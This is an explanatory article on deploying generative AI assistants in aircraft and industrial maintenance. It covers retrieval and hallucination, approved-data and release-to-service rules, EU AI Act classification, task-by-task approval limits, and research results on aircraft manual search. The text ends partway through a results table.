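# Controlling Generative AI in Maintenance and Engineering: Prompts, Document Sources, Tool Access and Human Approval

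## Engineering assistants and the rules for technical instructions

An engineering assistant is a computer system that uses generative AI to help people maintain, repair or design machines. A technician asks a question in ordinary language and receives an answer, a draft work instruction or a piece of control code. The assistant is built around a language model, a program that writes by predicting, one fragment at a time, what text is likely to follow the text it has received. The organisation that sets up the assistant adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before any user's question, and a document collection that the assistant may search. In this search, called retrieval, software finds passages relevant to the question and passes them to the model with the question. Many assistants also have tools, which are functions outside the model that it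 can call, such as a database query or a work-order form. An assistant that chooses and carries out a series of tool calls by itself is an agent.

Aircraft mechanics must work from the current revision of a document that a manufacturer has issued or a regulator has accepted for the particular machine. They may not follow other text just because it looks right. Technicians in plants and factories face similar restrictions to varying degrees. Much of the difficulty in making an assistant safe comes from getting a text generator to work within these rules.

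### One question, from the prompt to the bolt

Suppose a technician refitting a hydraulic pump asks the assistant for the tightening torque of the mounting bolts. This is about the simplest request an assistant will get, because the right answer is a single number.

The software first combines the question with the system prompt, which might include instructions to answer only from the supplied manual pages, cite the page, and decline if the pages do not contain the requested value. The model processes these instructions as input, like any other text. They make the wanted behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it, and they cannot identify the aircraft in the hangar if the question leaves that out.

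Retrieval comes next. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, built an assistant for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, and their design shows how the step works. A first model turns each manual page, treated as an image, into many lists of numbers (embeddings), one for each small patch of the page. It does the same for each fragment of the question. For every fragment the software finds the best-matching patch on a page, then adds up those best matches to score the page:

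score(question, page) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

where qᵢ is the embedding of the i-th fragment of the question and pⱼ that of the j-th patch. The five highest-scoring pages go to a second model, which writes the answer. For about one test question in fifteen, the correct page was not among the five.

The score measures resemblance, not whether a page is current or applies to this aircraft, so the designer has to add those conditions separately. Manuals also contain many tasks with similar names, and a torque value from the wrong task looks as authoritative as the right one. *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2026) gives the example of "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal", which are separate tasks in different parts of the same manual.

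The model may then need a fact that isn't in the manual, such as the part number of the pump fitted to this aircraft. To get it, the model outputs a short structured request that names a tool and the values to give it. Ordinary software then runs the tool and returns the result. If the request contains the wrong aircraft registration, the database will return accurate data about another aircraft. A tool that can write records has wider effects than one that only reads them, because the next shift will rely on a wrong entry in a work order.

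The assistant answers with a number, a unit and a page reference. The page may exist but not contain the number. Even if the number is correct, the answer may be unsafe because it omits conditions given in the manual, such as that the value applies only to lubricated threads.

People have also made this mistake of selecting only some steps without AI. A 2008 Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on maintenance errors describes the crash of a Beech 1900D at Charlotte, North Carolina, in January 2003. An engineer found the elevator cable tension too low and performed only the steps of the rigging procedure that seemed to concern tension, although the manufacturer required the whole procedure. One skipped step was a cross-check that might have revealed that the elevator had lost about half its nose-down travel. The aircraft was also overloaded and tail-heavy, and all 21 people aboard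 died. Asking an assistant about cable tension could lead to the same mistake, because retrieval favours passages that match the question and a check at the end of a procedure may not mention tension.

A person should approve the assistant's answer before work begins, ideally with the cited page open. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough, which is known as automation bias, so the approval step can be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

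Errors in the last step, the work itself, do not always show in the machine. In June 1990 a windscreen blew out of a British Airways jet during the climb, and the pilot was pulled partway out. The shift manager who fitted the windscreen had chosen the bolts by matching them against an old one, without consulting the parts catalogue, and most were about 0.66 mm too narrow. His torque-limiting screwdriver clicked, but apparently because threads were slipping in the anchor nuts, so a correct torque figure would not have helped him. The ATSB report also covers a Japan Airlines 747 whose rear pressure bulkhead had a faulty repair that left one row of rivets carrying a load meant for more than one. The aircraft made over 12,000 flights and went through six major checks before the bulkhead failed.

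### Why a fluent instruction may have no source

A language model does not look up a torque in the way a database does. At each point in the answer it assigns a score to every possible next fragment of text, or token, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one. The usual conversion is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where sᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature. Training has shaped the scores so that the output resembles the text the model learned from. Maintenance manuals are full of sentences in which "tighten the bolts to" precedes a number and a unit, so some number and unit will score highly whether or not the model has received the page that governs this pump. The grammar of an instruction is much easier to reproduce than its one variable fact. The result, if no retrieved document contains the figure, is an unsupported statement, often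 called a hallucination.

Supplying the right page helps a great deal because the model then tends to assign the figure on that page a much higher probability than the alternatives. Ha and colleagues give the risk of hallucinated responses as one reason for using retrieval. But the page only shifts the probabilities, so the model can still copy a figure from the neighbouring row of a table, or insert a typical value when the page doesn't give one.

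The same formula explains why one question can get two answers. Suppose there are only two candidates, "25" with a score of 2 and "35" with a score of 1. At T = 1 the software draws "25" about 73 percent of the time and "35" about 27 percent. At T = 0.5 the split is 88 to 12. Near zero it picks "25" practically every time, which makes the answer repeatable but does not make it correct. Even then, the answer can change if a rewording alters which pages retrieval returns, someone updates the document collection, the supplier replaces the model, or small rounding differences in the hardware reverse the order of two nearly tied candidates. An organisation that tests a question only once therefore learns little about what answer the next technician will get.

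### Approved data, revisions and sign-off

Long before generative AI, hazardous industries had ways to stop staff from following wrong instructions when working on machines. These rely on approved data, meaning the manuals, drawings, bulletins and procedures that an organisation is authorised or required to use.

US law restricts which methods can be used to maintain or alter an aircraft. Under 14 CFR 43.13(a), published in eCFR as *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)*, each person doing this work must use the "methods, techniques, and practices prescribed in the current manufacturer's maintenance manual", the manufacturer's Instructions for Continued Airworthiness, or other methods acceptable to the Administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), except as noted in § 43.16. Paragraph (c) adds that a certificated airline's maintenance manual generally counts as an acceptable means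 of compliance. An AI assistant's instructions have no standing of their own under this rule and can be used only to the extent that the methods they describe come from one of these sources.

The European Union's counterpart is point 145.A.45 of Part-145, the rules for approved maintenance organisations. The amended text requires an organisation to "hold and use applicable current maintenance data" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). The United Kingdom kept closely similar rules after leaving the EU, and *M.A.401 Maintenance data*, from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), lists what qualifies: the regulator's own requirements and standards, airworthiness directives (mandatory orders about a known unsafe condition), the manufacturer's continuing-airworthiness instructions, and instructions that a maintenance organisation has modified through its authorised procedure.

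"Current" means the latest revision. Manufacturers amend their manuals, so a torque value from last year may now be wrong. In *FAQ n.19104*, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, expects a maintenance organisation to control the amendment status of every document it uses and to check regularly that it is receiving all amendments. If the organisation gets data through its customer's distribution system, subscribing to that system is not enough, and the organisation must also verify the data with the original author. If data is missing or out of date, the organisation may not perform the maintenance or release the aircraft.

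Whether an instruction is "applicable" depends on its effectivity, meaning the particular machines, serial numbers or configurations it covers. EASA notes that manufacturers usually customise the data for large aircraft by model, configuration and modification. *Technical Documentation Challenges in Aviation Maintenance* (Avers, Johnson and colleagues, 2012), the report of an FAA workshop, says that a repair shop is likely to have different work instructions for each aircraft in the building, even where all are the same type. If a service bulletin changed the pump bolts on one of two sister aircraft, the torque figure for each aircraft is genuine but wrong for the other.

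Technicians normally get their instructions through a work card, a sheet or screen that sets out the job. Point 145.A.45(e) requires the organisation either to transcribe the maintenance data accurately onto the card or to refer precisely to the task in the manual. The organisation must also divide long or complex tasks into clear stages. The associated UK guidance, CAA's *AMC1 145.A.45(e) Maintenance data*, says these stages should mark where work can stop, and that cards should show what each person did. A 1991 accident described in the ATSB report shows why. One shift removed some of the screws from the tail of a Brasilia airliner and did not record that it had started the work. The next shift signed the aircraft back into service. Part of the tail separated in flight and 14 people died.

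Jo reads the regulations strictly: technicians must read the certified manual itself, even if a rewritten version means the same. The EU text is a little more permissive because it allows a transcribed card, but the transcription must be accurate, which is hard to claim for a model that paraphrases by default. Under point 145.A.45(d), an organisation may modify a maintenance instruction only through a procedure in its exposition (the manual that describes how it operates). It must also demonstrate that the change maintains or improves the standard of maintenance, and inform the instruction's author. Reordering steps or merging two warnings is arguably such a change, and the text contains no exemption for changes made by software.

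Process plants and factories have a similar discipline called management of change, a formal process for reviewing and authorising changes to equipment, software or procedures before making them. To alter a shutdown setting or a control program, engineers write down the change, assess what it could affect, get authorisation, and update the drawings and procedures to match. Code from an assistant should go through the same process as code from an engineer.

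After maintenance, authorised certifying staff issue a certificate of release to service under point 145.A.50 once they have verified that the organisation has properly carried out all the maintenance ordered, taking into account the maintenance data. Critical tasks also need an error-capturing method, which in practice is often a second inspection. The organisation must keep its detailed maintenance records and the associated data for three years, although for manufacturers' manuals EASA accepts that recording the revision status may be enough. If staff use an assistant that cannot show which revision an answer came from, that record is incomplete.

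The manuals themselves can be wrong. At the FAA workshop, an inspector whose group reviewed about 1,200 packages of manufacturers' instructions a year said it found errors in almost every project. Point 145.A.45(c) requires organisations to record inaccurate or ambiguous data and notify its author. An assistant that makes an ambiguous passage seem clear may hide a defect the technician should have reported.

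### Why organisations want assistants anyway

Approved data is bulky and hard to search. The workshop report describes an Airbus A320 that left a runway because someone had cross-wired an anti-skid connector. According to the report, work on that connector involved 73 references, which weighed 6.25 pounds (2.8 kg) when printed. Keyword search only partly helps. Ha and colleagues point out that one manufacturer may call a part a "washer" while another calls it a "spacer", and that a search for "bolt" returns far too many results.

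A common claim is that technicians spend 20 to 40 percent of their time searching. Ha and colleagues give that range and credit it to the human-factors researcher Hobbs. Hobbs's 2008 report for ATSB gives 25 to 40 percent, attributes the figure to the FAA, and describes it as time "dealing with maintenance documentation", which would include reading instructions and filling in records. Jo cites field reports for "up to 30%". The burden is evidently large, but none of these percentages measures how much of it a better search could remove.

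Some technicians respond by not looking up the procedure. In a European study that ATSB cites, 34 percent of aircraft engineers acknowledged that they had not followed the formal procedure on their most recent task. In another survey, about half the airline maintenance personnel had consulted a "black book", a private notebook of technical data, within the previous six months. Avers and colleagues report that 36 percent of the violations in an analysis of FAA enforcement cases against mechanics involved failure to use the proper documentation. An assistant that brings up the right page in seconds could therefore make work safer, and it would be unfair to compare it with an ideal technician who always reads the manual.

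Difficulty finding the right page is only one reason people skip the manual, and faster retrieval will not persuade someone who has found the page and disagrees with it. The European engineers most often said that there was a quicker or easier way, or that the procedure was unclear. In a US survey, only 18 percent of technicians agreed that the manual describes the easiest way to do a procedure.

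Manufacturers and software companies are already working on AI for documentation and maintenance. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral AI in May 2026, and an Airbus specialist has named documentation among the first applications, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026). AirPro News's *WebAI Frontline Cuts Aircraft Manual Search To 20 Minutes* (2026) describes a product that runs a 34,000-page manual set on an iPad with no network connection. The reported cut in search time for an engine change, from 16 hours to 20 minutes, is best treated as a vendor's claim, and a faster search is no evidence that the product found the right pages. Boeing unveiled its Dataliner platform on 20 October 2026. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Boeing lance Dataliner, une nouvelle plateforme d'IA pour la maintenance aéronautique*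 (2026) presents it as an AI platform for analysing aviation data, which need not involve writing instructions. The term "AI for maintenance" covers both documentation tools and data-analysis platforms, and their risks differ considerably.

### Requested limits and enforced limits

Anyone judging such a product has to ask what happens if the model ignores each safeguard. A requested limit is an instruction in the prompt, for example to use only the supplied pages, never state a torque without a source, or not open a work order unless the user confirms. It works only when the model complies. An enforced limit is part of the software or the organisation around the model and holds whatever the model produces. For example, if the assistant's database account has no write permission, the model cannot use it to change a record. A filter can compare each number in a draft with the cited page and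 block the draft if any are missing from that page. An approval gate stops a generated instruction, program or action until an authorised person accepts it.

Jo's search system uses both a request and enforced limits. A prompt asks the model to return only a reordered list of candidate tasks, by number. The software gives the model task titles but never the text of a procedure, and if the model's output is not a valid list, the software discards it and shows the ordinary search ranking. The technician then opens the chosen task in the airline's certified viewer. Even if the model failed completely, these limits would prevent it from showing anyone an invented torque value. It can still rank the wrong task first, and in trials with licensed technicians, about one search in eleven did not bring up the right task among the first ten.

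An enforced limit guarantees only the condition built into it. The filter on numbers would stop an invented torque value but pass a genuine one for the sister aircraft, unless it also checked effectivity. A work-order system can block the release of a card that lacks an authorised signature, but it cannot ensure that the person signing has consulted the manual.

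## Deciding which tasks the assistant may do

A technician who can ask an assistant for a manual page can usually also ask it to write a procedure, explain a vibration reading or suggest a new alarm limit, since one model handles all these requests. The organisation should decide which tasks to permit before anyone writes a prompt, because the permitted tasks determine which limits the software must enforce. "Maintenance support" is too broad a task to judge, but "find the procedure for replacing this pump" and "decide whether this crack can wait until the next check" are narrow enough, and the organisation should treat these two requests very differently.

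### Four questions about each task

For each task, the organisation can ask:

1. How bad would an undetected error be?
2. Could someone undo it?
3. Would someone notice it before it caused harm?
4. Does an approved answer already exist?

Severity means the worst credible result of an error, which depends on where the output goes. A wrong part number on a purchase request delays a delivery, but the same number on a work card could lead a mechanic to fit undersized bolts to a windscreen frame.

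Whether someone can undo an error often depends on when they catch it. A planner can delete a bad draft, and can correct a wrong work-order entry until the next shift acts on it, but once a technician has drilled a hole, nobody can undo it.

A technician's check can catch an error only if the technician can see that something is wrong. A page for the wrong brake valve has the wrong title at the top, but a wrong torque value gives no such sign.

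The design depends most on whether an approved answer already exists. If it does, the assistant should retrieve it without changing the wording. If it doesn't, the model's answer is a proposal and needs approval from someone with the authority to approve new instructions. A reviewer has nothing to compare the answer with when the manual doesn't cover the question, and these may be the cases where organisations are most tempted to use an assistant.

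It is easiest to check first whether an approved answer exists. If it does, the organisation can let the assistant find and display it, and treat any rewriting as a separate task. If it doesn't, the decision depends next on how serious an error could be. If an error could injure someone or wreck equipment, and people could not undo it or would probably not notice it, the assistant may gather documents but a person should work out the answer. If people would notice a serious error in time to reverse it, the assistant may write a draft for a named approver. If errors would be minor, occasional checks of the output are enough.

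Engineers will recognise part of this from failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and the chance of detection. The four questions leave out likelihood because nobody knows the assistant's error rate on the organisation's own manuals until someone tests it. Even if only 1 percent of answers are wrong, staff who ask 1,000 questions a week and catch nine in ten errors will still act on about one wrong answer a week.

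### Plant networks and safety decisions

Operators of power stations, waterworks and similar plants have official guidance on part of this decision in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other security agencies from the US and six other countries. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment.

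The agencies classify uses of AI with the Purdue model, a widely used scheme that divides a plant's devices and networks into levels. Level 0 contains sensors and actuators, and Level 1 contains the controllers that run a machine or process, including programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Level 2 contains the systems operators use to supervise a single process or line, and Level 3 contains site-wide systems, such as the historian that stores past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to the agencies, predictive models, such as one that flags early signs of a failing machine, typically run at Levels 0 to 3, while large language models are typically used at Levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the OT network.

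"Typically" describes common practice, and the agencies do not forbid a language model at a lower level. A model's errors can also do damage outside the level where it runs. A model on an office computer can write a faulty PLC program that an engineer then loads at Level 1, and a technician can write down a wrong torque value at Level 4 and take it to the pump.

The agencies take a firmer position on safety, by which they always mean physical safety. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that it can produce plausible but false information. They conclude that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". This is just short of a ban, and it applies to making decisions, so a model may still find documents for the person who decides. That distinction can disappear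 under pressure, because an operator with thirty seconds to act on a single on-screen recommendation is hardly making an independent decision.

When AI only makes recommendations, CISA and its partners suggest putting those recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. They urge caution with AI that influences controls directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They also advise owners to check first whether an established technology would meet the need. An ordinary database query, for instance, is enough to find an alarm's current setting.

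The guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk listed is that the operator might replace equipment too early. A missed failure would be worse, but the assessment doesn't list it as a risk, although it does require reliable detection. Asking how bad an undetected error would be should reveal this risk.

All of this is voluntary. The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and does not override existing legal obligations.

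### How much authority the assistant has

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) sorts aviation AI by its authority relative to the person using it (summarised in EASA, 2026). Level 0 covers background automation that has no direct user and no link to decisions. At Level 1, AI helps a person gather information, analyse it or make a decision. At Level 2, the AI and the person work together, and the AI takes some decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, the AI may run operations with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are unrelated to the Purdue levels of a plant network.

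A manual-search assistant would fit Level 1. An agent that opens work orders while a planner supervises would fit Level 2, and one that reschedules inspections overnight without supervision would fit Level 3.

A task at a low level can still cause harm. An assistant that quotes torque values and one that suggests how many filters to reorder are both at Level 1, but a wrong torque value can leave a bolt loose. The levels are more useful as a warning about giving an assistant more autonomy. When an organisation lets a Level 1 assistant act by itself, it may remove the step where someone would have noticed a mistake, so it has to answer the four questions again.

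EASA's detailed AI requirements are still proposals. On 10 November 2025 the agency published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment containing draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. On 3 June 2026 it proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which is guidance meant to support future rules. The September paper still describes both as proposals.

The rules on approved data and release to service are settled, and they apply regardless of which software found the instruction. It is less clear when a maintenance assistant needs qualification, which is formal evidence that a tool is dependable enough for its use. EASA favours a risk-based test for each area of aviation. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should be qualified if people rely on that output in safety-related work without such verification.

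It is unclear whether a manual assistant would need qualification. Checking the cited page confirms the torque value, but not its effectivity or any conditions given elsewhere. If EASA accepted this check as full verification, many assistants could avoid qualification; otherwise, their developers would have much more to prove. The agency has made clear that having a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

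### When the EU's high-risk duties apply

The EU's AI Act requires risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, among other things, for "high-risk" systems. Not every maintenance tool is in that class, and the duties have not yet started for those that are. Some vendors nevertheless give customers the impression that the law has already settled how risky these tools are. Maxiron, for example, claims that industrial safety and critical infrastructure applications are high-risk under the Act, and that most organisations running AI-powered asset management tools do not yet comply.

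Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems on a list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. A system already on the market before its date must meet these duties only if its design later changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

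Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes these two routes into the high-risk class. Under the product route, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by the listed laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment.

Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore cannot avoid this classification just by calling its product "user assistance", because a wrong torque value can endanger people.

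The better argument for a manual assistant is that search software on a technician's tablet is not part of the pump being serviced. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a safety component as something that is, or is intended to be, part of the regulated product. An assistant that drafts PLC code is probably not a safety component either, although the finished code has to meet the safety rules for the machine. These are interpretations of a draft that the Commission published in May, before the amendment, and neither the draft nor the amendment mentions maintenance assistants by name.

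Tools that monitor equipment are more likely to qualify. The Commission's draft lists detecting wear in safety-related parts as a possible safety function, and a remote service can count as a component. The draft also uses the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material to determine a system's intended purpose. Advertising monitoring software as a way to prevent accidents may therefore help put it in the high-risk class.

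The European Union moved the detailed requirements for AI safety components in machinery into machinery law, where the Commission must add them in time to apply by 2 August 2028. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements.

The list of sensitive uses covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, adds that the operator must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. So the same software could be high-risk at a designated water company but not at one without that designation.

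The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* collects the Commission's examples of what is in and out of scope. AI-based interaction with a technical user guide for network maintenance, which is close to a documentation assistant, is out of scope. A tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is also out of scope, because the existing safety systems keep working independently. The boundary is less clear for electricity grids. Anomaly detection is in scope when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but out of scope when it gives a human operator something to check. Many real products do both, and their operators would need legal advice.

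Whatever the risk class of an AI system, organisations that provide or use it must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Eight tasks, sorted

EU law does not class most documentation assistants as high-risk, so the organisation has to set most of the limits itself. The table applies the four questions to eight common tasks. The safety trip in the last row is an automatic shutdown that operates when a measurement such as pressure passes a limit.

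| Task | Permitted use | Reason | Required approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a manual page | Search, then open the page in the approved viewer | An approved answer exists, and the technician can see the page's title and revision | None for the search; the technician confirms revision and effectivity before work |
| State a torque value | Show the value only beside its source page, with any conditions | An approved answer exists, but a wrong number looks plausible | The technician checks the page; a second person inspects critical tasks |
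| Summarise a machine's repair history | Read the records and link each statement to its source | Readers may not notice a missing entry, though the records stay intact | The responsible engineer opens the records before relying on the summary |
| Suggest causes of a fault | List possible checks, each with its approved troubleshooting procedure | A wrong suggestion usually costs time, and a test often exposes it | The technician chooses the check; approved data governs the repair |
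| Draft a work card | Draft from current approved data, copying values and warnings exactly | A missing step may stay hidden until after the work | An authorised person compares the whole draft with the source |
| Write PLC code for a non-safety function | Write and test code away from the live controller | Engineers can restore the old program but cannot undo what the machine did | A controls engineer reviews the code; management of change authorises loading |
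| Decide whether damage can stay unrepaired | Find limits, drawings and past cases, but give no verdict | Beyond the published limits there is no approved answer, and a crack can grow unseen | The manufacturer or another authorised design organisation decides |
| Change a safety trip setting | Find the present setting and its documents, but propose no value | An error may stay hidden until an emergency | A safety engineer assesses the change; management of change authorises it; a person enters and tests it |

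Suppose a vessel is rated for 14 bar, normally runs at 9 and has a trip at 12. If someone mistakenly lowers the trip to 8, the plant shuts down and everyone knows something is wrong. But if someone transposes the digits and enters 21, the plant runs normally, perhaps for years, until the pressure rises and the trip does nothing. Because such a mistake can stay hidden, the assistant should not even propose a trip value. A plausible number on the screen could influence the engineer who is supposed to work it out independently.

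Fault-finding is the most debatable task in the table. A suggestion can focus a technician's attention on one cause, and an intermittent fault may disappear after a technician replaces a part, even if that part did not cause it. An organisation whose machines have many intermittent faults could reasonably restrict the assistant to finding the troubleshooting procedure.

Conversations also move from one row to another. An engineer who has just read a summary of a crack's history may ask, "So can it wait?" Permission has to depend on what the assistant is about to produce, regardless of the first question.

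### Will strict limits push staff to public chatbots?

A strict policy could lead to more bad instructions in the workshop than a looser one, because technicians whose approved assistant refuses to help may ask a public chatbot on their phones. That chatbot normally lacks the organisation's current manuals and the aircraft's modification record, and the person who signs for the work may never learn that anyone used it. This is plausible because many technicians already consult private "black books".

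Using the assistant also carries a security risk. CISA and its partners advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially ones that outside parties host. They warn in particular that network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety-related information have lasting value to attackers. A technician who pastes a PLC logic diagram into a public chatbot to find a fault may disclose all three kinds of information at once.

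This argument supports permitting useful tasks promptly, but it gives little reason to permit dangerous ones. People want help finding pages and reading repair histories many times a week, and the table lists both as allowed. They change trip settings far less often, and the change already needs other people's approval, so an individual technician loses little time because of the limit on that task. Loosening the limit would also create a new problem, because a wrong setting from the company's assistant would appear to have the company's support, whereas the technician knows that a public chatbot is not an approved source.

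The pressure is greatest over values such as torques, which technicians want immediately. If the approved assistant opens the right page with the value highlighted, it can be nearly as quick as a chatbot and much safer. When it refuses a request, it should offer the relevant document and name the person who can decide. Managers should also ask technicians what they still look up elsewhere, because monitoring the company network will not detect questions typed into a personal phone.

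## Setting the prompt and limiting what the assistant may write

When a technician asks how to remove a part, the assistant can bring up the task in the manual, show a few words copied from it, or write a new answer based on it. The language model only has to rank task titles for the first design, and give the position of the words in a document for the second. For the third, it has to produce every word the technician reads, including the numbers and warnings. Researchers have built all three designs for aircraft manuals, and their experiments can help an organisation see what it gains and loses by letting the model write more.

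### Ranking task titles

The language model writes least in Jo's search system, where it only reorders task titles. Technicians read the procedures in their certified viewer. The software makes an embedding in advance of each task's title and its place in the manual, such as "Landing Gear → Brake System → Gear Brake → Removal". Jo left the procedure text out of the embeddings because it changes more often between revisions than the titles do. When a technician asks a question, the software selects the 50 closest tasks and passes their titles, chapter names and identification numbers to the model, which returns a list such as [1, 4, 2, 5, 3], with the best match first.

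Researchers usually score this kind of search by recall at k, the share of correct results that appear among the first k. Each of Jo's test questions has one correct task, so recall at 5 is the share of questions for which that task is among the first five results.

To test the system, Jo had GPT-4o write 49,643 search queries, some with deliberate typing errors, for 8,229 tasks in Boeing 737 manuals. Without reordering by a language model, recall at 5 was 85.34 percent. When Llama 3.3 70B reordered the 50 candidates, recall at 5 rose to 91.64 percent, and the share of queries with the correct task in first place rose from 60.65 to 79.24 percent. A much smaller model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) still reached 91.02 percent recall at 5, so a workshop could run this kind of assistant on its own hardware. Reordering can't recover a task that the first search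 left out of the 50 candidates. When the model received only 10 candidates, recall at 5 fell to 88.18 percent.

Ten licensed technicians at a Korean airline then used the system to find ten tasks each, once in English and once in Korean. Over 197 searches, the correct task was among the first five results 86.3 percent of the time, compared with about 91 percent for the same reordering model on the generated queries. Searches in Korean did worse than searches in English, as expected with English manuals.

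The searches took 18 seconds on average. Jo compares this with 6.35 minutes for experienced technicians and 15.41 minutes for juniors, a reduction of more than 95 percent. However, the participants estimated both of the longer times, the junior one from memory of their early careers. They also knew the official title of each task before they searched, which a technician dealing with a real fault may not. The saving is probably still real, because even if the experienced technicians had overestimated fivefold, the old method would have taken 76 seconds.

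Some failures were easy to notice. One technician typed "l2 ceiling pnl remove", meaning the ceiling panel at the second door on the left, and the system did not find "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal". A technician who sees ten irrelevant titles will search again. Tasks with nearly identical titles are more dangerous. Jo found cleaning tasks that had almost the same title but differed in maintenance stage, tools or steps. The model receives only titles and chapter names, so it cannot tell such tasks apart, and the technician has to open both and compare them. Filters for revision and effectivity would remove some wrong candidates, but not a wrong task that applies to the same aircraft.

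The system also has a gap in its protection. Technicians can preview a task before they open the certified viewer, and a different model produces the preview by transcribing images of the manual pages. In a check of 40 manuals, that model got 1.85 percent of characters wrong. Jo regards this as dependable with minimal editing, but a single wrong character can turn 25 into 35. Previewing an image of the page itself would be safer.

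### Copying words by position

A technician who has opened the right task may still have to search several pages for one value. In *SEBRAG*, Signé, Belkacem and colleagues (2025) have the model answer a question by selecting existing text instead of writing its own. The researchers work at Airbus Protect, an Airbus subsidiary, and the University of Toulouse.

Retrieval first supplies five passages, and software numbers every word in them. The prompt tells the model to respond only by calling a function with three values: the document, the position of the first word and the position of the last. In one example, the question is "What is this aircraft used for?" and the correct response gives document 1 and positions 149 and 153. Software copies words 149 through 153, and the technician reads "sporting, recreation and tourist flying". Because the software copies the answer directly from the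 passages, the model cannot show the technician a number that is not in them, even if it chooses the wrong words.

The model can still point to the wrong words. In one test, models received the exact text to find and only had to return its position. Without numbered words, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 3 percent of the time and a version of DeepSeek-R1 6 percent, because they could not count words reliably. Numbering the words raised these rates to 59 and 76 percent. Both models are nearly two years old, and newer ones may do better.

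Some of the misses were off by more than a word or two. The DeepSeek model's word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words relative to the length of the correct text, was 21 percent. Exact matches contribute no errors, so if the rate is an average over the test items, the 24 percent that missed had an average error rate of almost 90 percent. Small errors can be dangerous too. If a manual says "Do not reuse the gasket" and the selection starts two words late, the technician reads "reuse the gasket", even though every word comes from the manual. Software can prevent this by widening each selection to the whole step and adding any warning printed above it.

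Signé and colleagues also compared copied answers with composed ones, using 100 questions about the maintenance manual of a small leisure aircraft. The overlap score (ROUGE-1) measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The consistency score is a separate model's estimate of how well the answer agrees with the source passages. A perfect score on either is 1.

| Model | Type of answer | Overlap with reference | Consistency with source |
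|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Composed | 0.477 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Copied | 0.377 | 0.939 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version | Composed | 0.313 | 0.794 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version | Copied | 0.365 | 0.931 |

Copying improved consistency for both models, but it made Llama's answers less similar to the reference answers. An organisation that chooses copying may therefore get fewer unsupported statements but more answers that don't address the question.

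When the researchers made sure that the passages contained the answer, the consistency of composed answers rose to 0.920 for Llama and 0.876 for DeepSeek, much closer to the 0.943 and 0.933 for copied answers. Composed answers seem to go wrong most often when retrieval has missed the right page. The scores are rough. Copied text scored below 1 even though all its words came from the passages, and a second grading model marked correct answers to one question as hallucinated in three of six cases.

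A model limited to copying text will select irrelevant text when the page with the answer is missing, because the prompt requires it to select something. Signé and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a way for the model to report that it found no answer. Their system also returns only one continuous piece of text, so it can't provide both a torque value and its condition when they are on separate pages.

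An organisation that wants copied answers may not need a large language model. The researchers also tried ModernBERT, a much smaller model trained to mark where an answer starts and ends. It scored 0.375 for overlap, about the same as the two larger models when they copied, but its consistency score of 0.871 was lower than theirs.

### Composing an answer from retrieved pages

Ha and colleagues built a Cessna 172 assistant in which a model reads five retrieved pages and writes the answer. They argue that if a system returns only pages, technicians still have to read and interpret them. Their best examples support this. When asked for the torque range for half-inch steel tubing, the assistant replied "450 to 500 inch-pounds" and named the correct table and column. A written answer can also combine facts from several pages, explain an abbreviation or respond in the technician's own language.

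The researchers tested retrieval with 400 questions about the manual. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and reference answers, and two maintenance researchers and two certified mechanics checked them. There were 100 questions each about procedures, diagrams, cautions and specifications. A question may have more than one correct page, and recall at k then gives partial credit:

recall at k = correct pages among the first k results / all correct pages

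If an answer needs two pages and the first five results include one of them, recall at 5 for that question is 50 percent.

| Type of question | Recall at 1 | Recall at 3 | Recall at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 73.50% | 91.50% | 95.00% |
| Diagrams | 47.33% | 75.50% | 84.00% |
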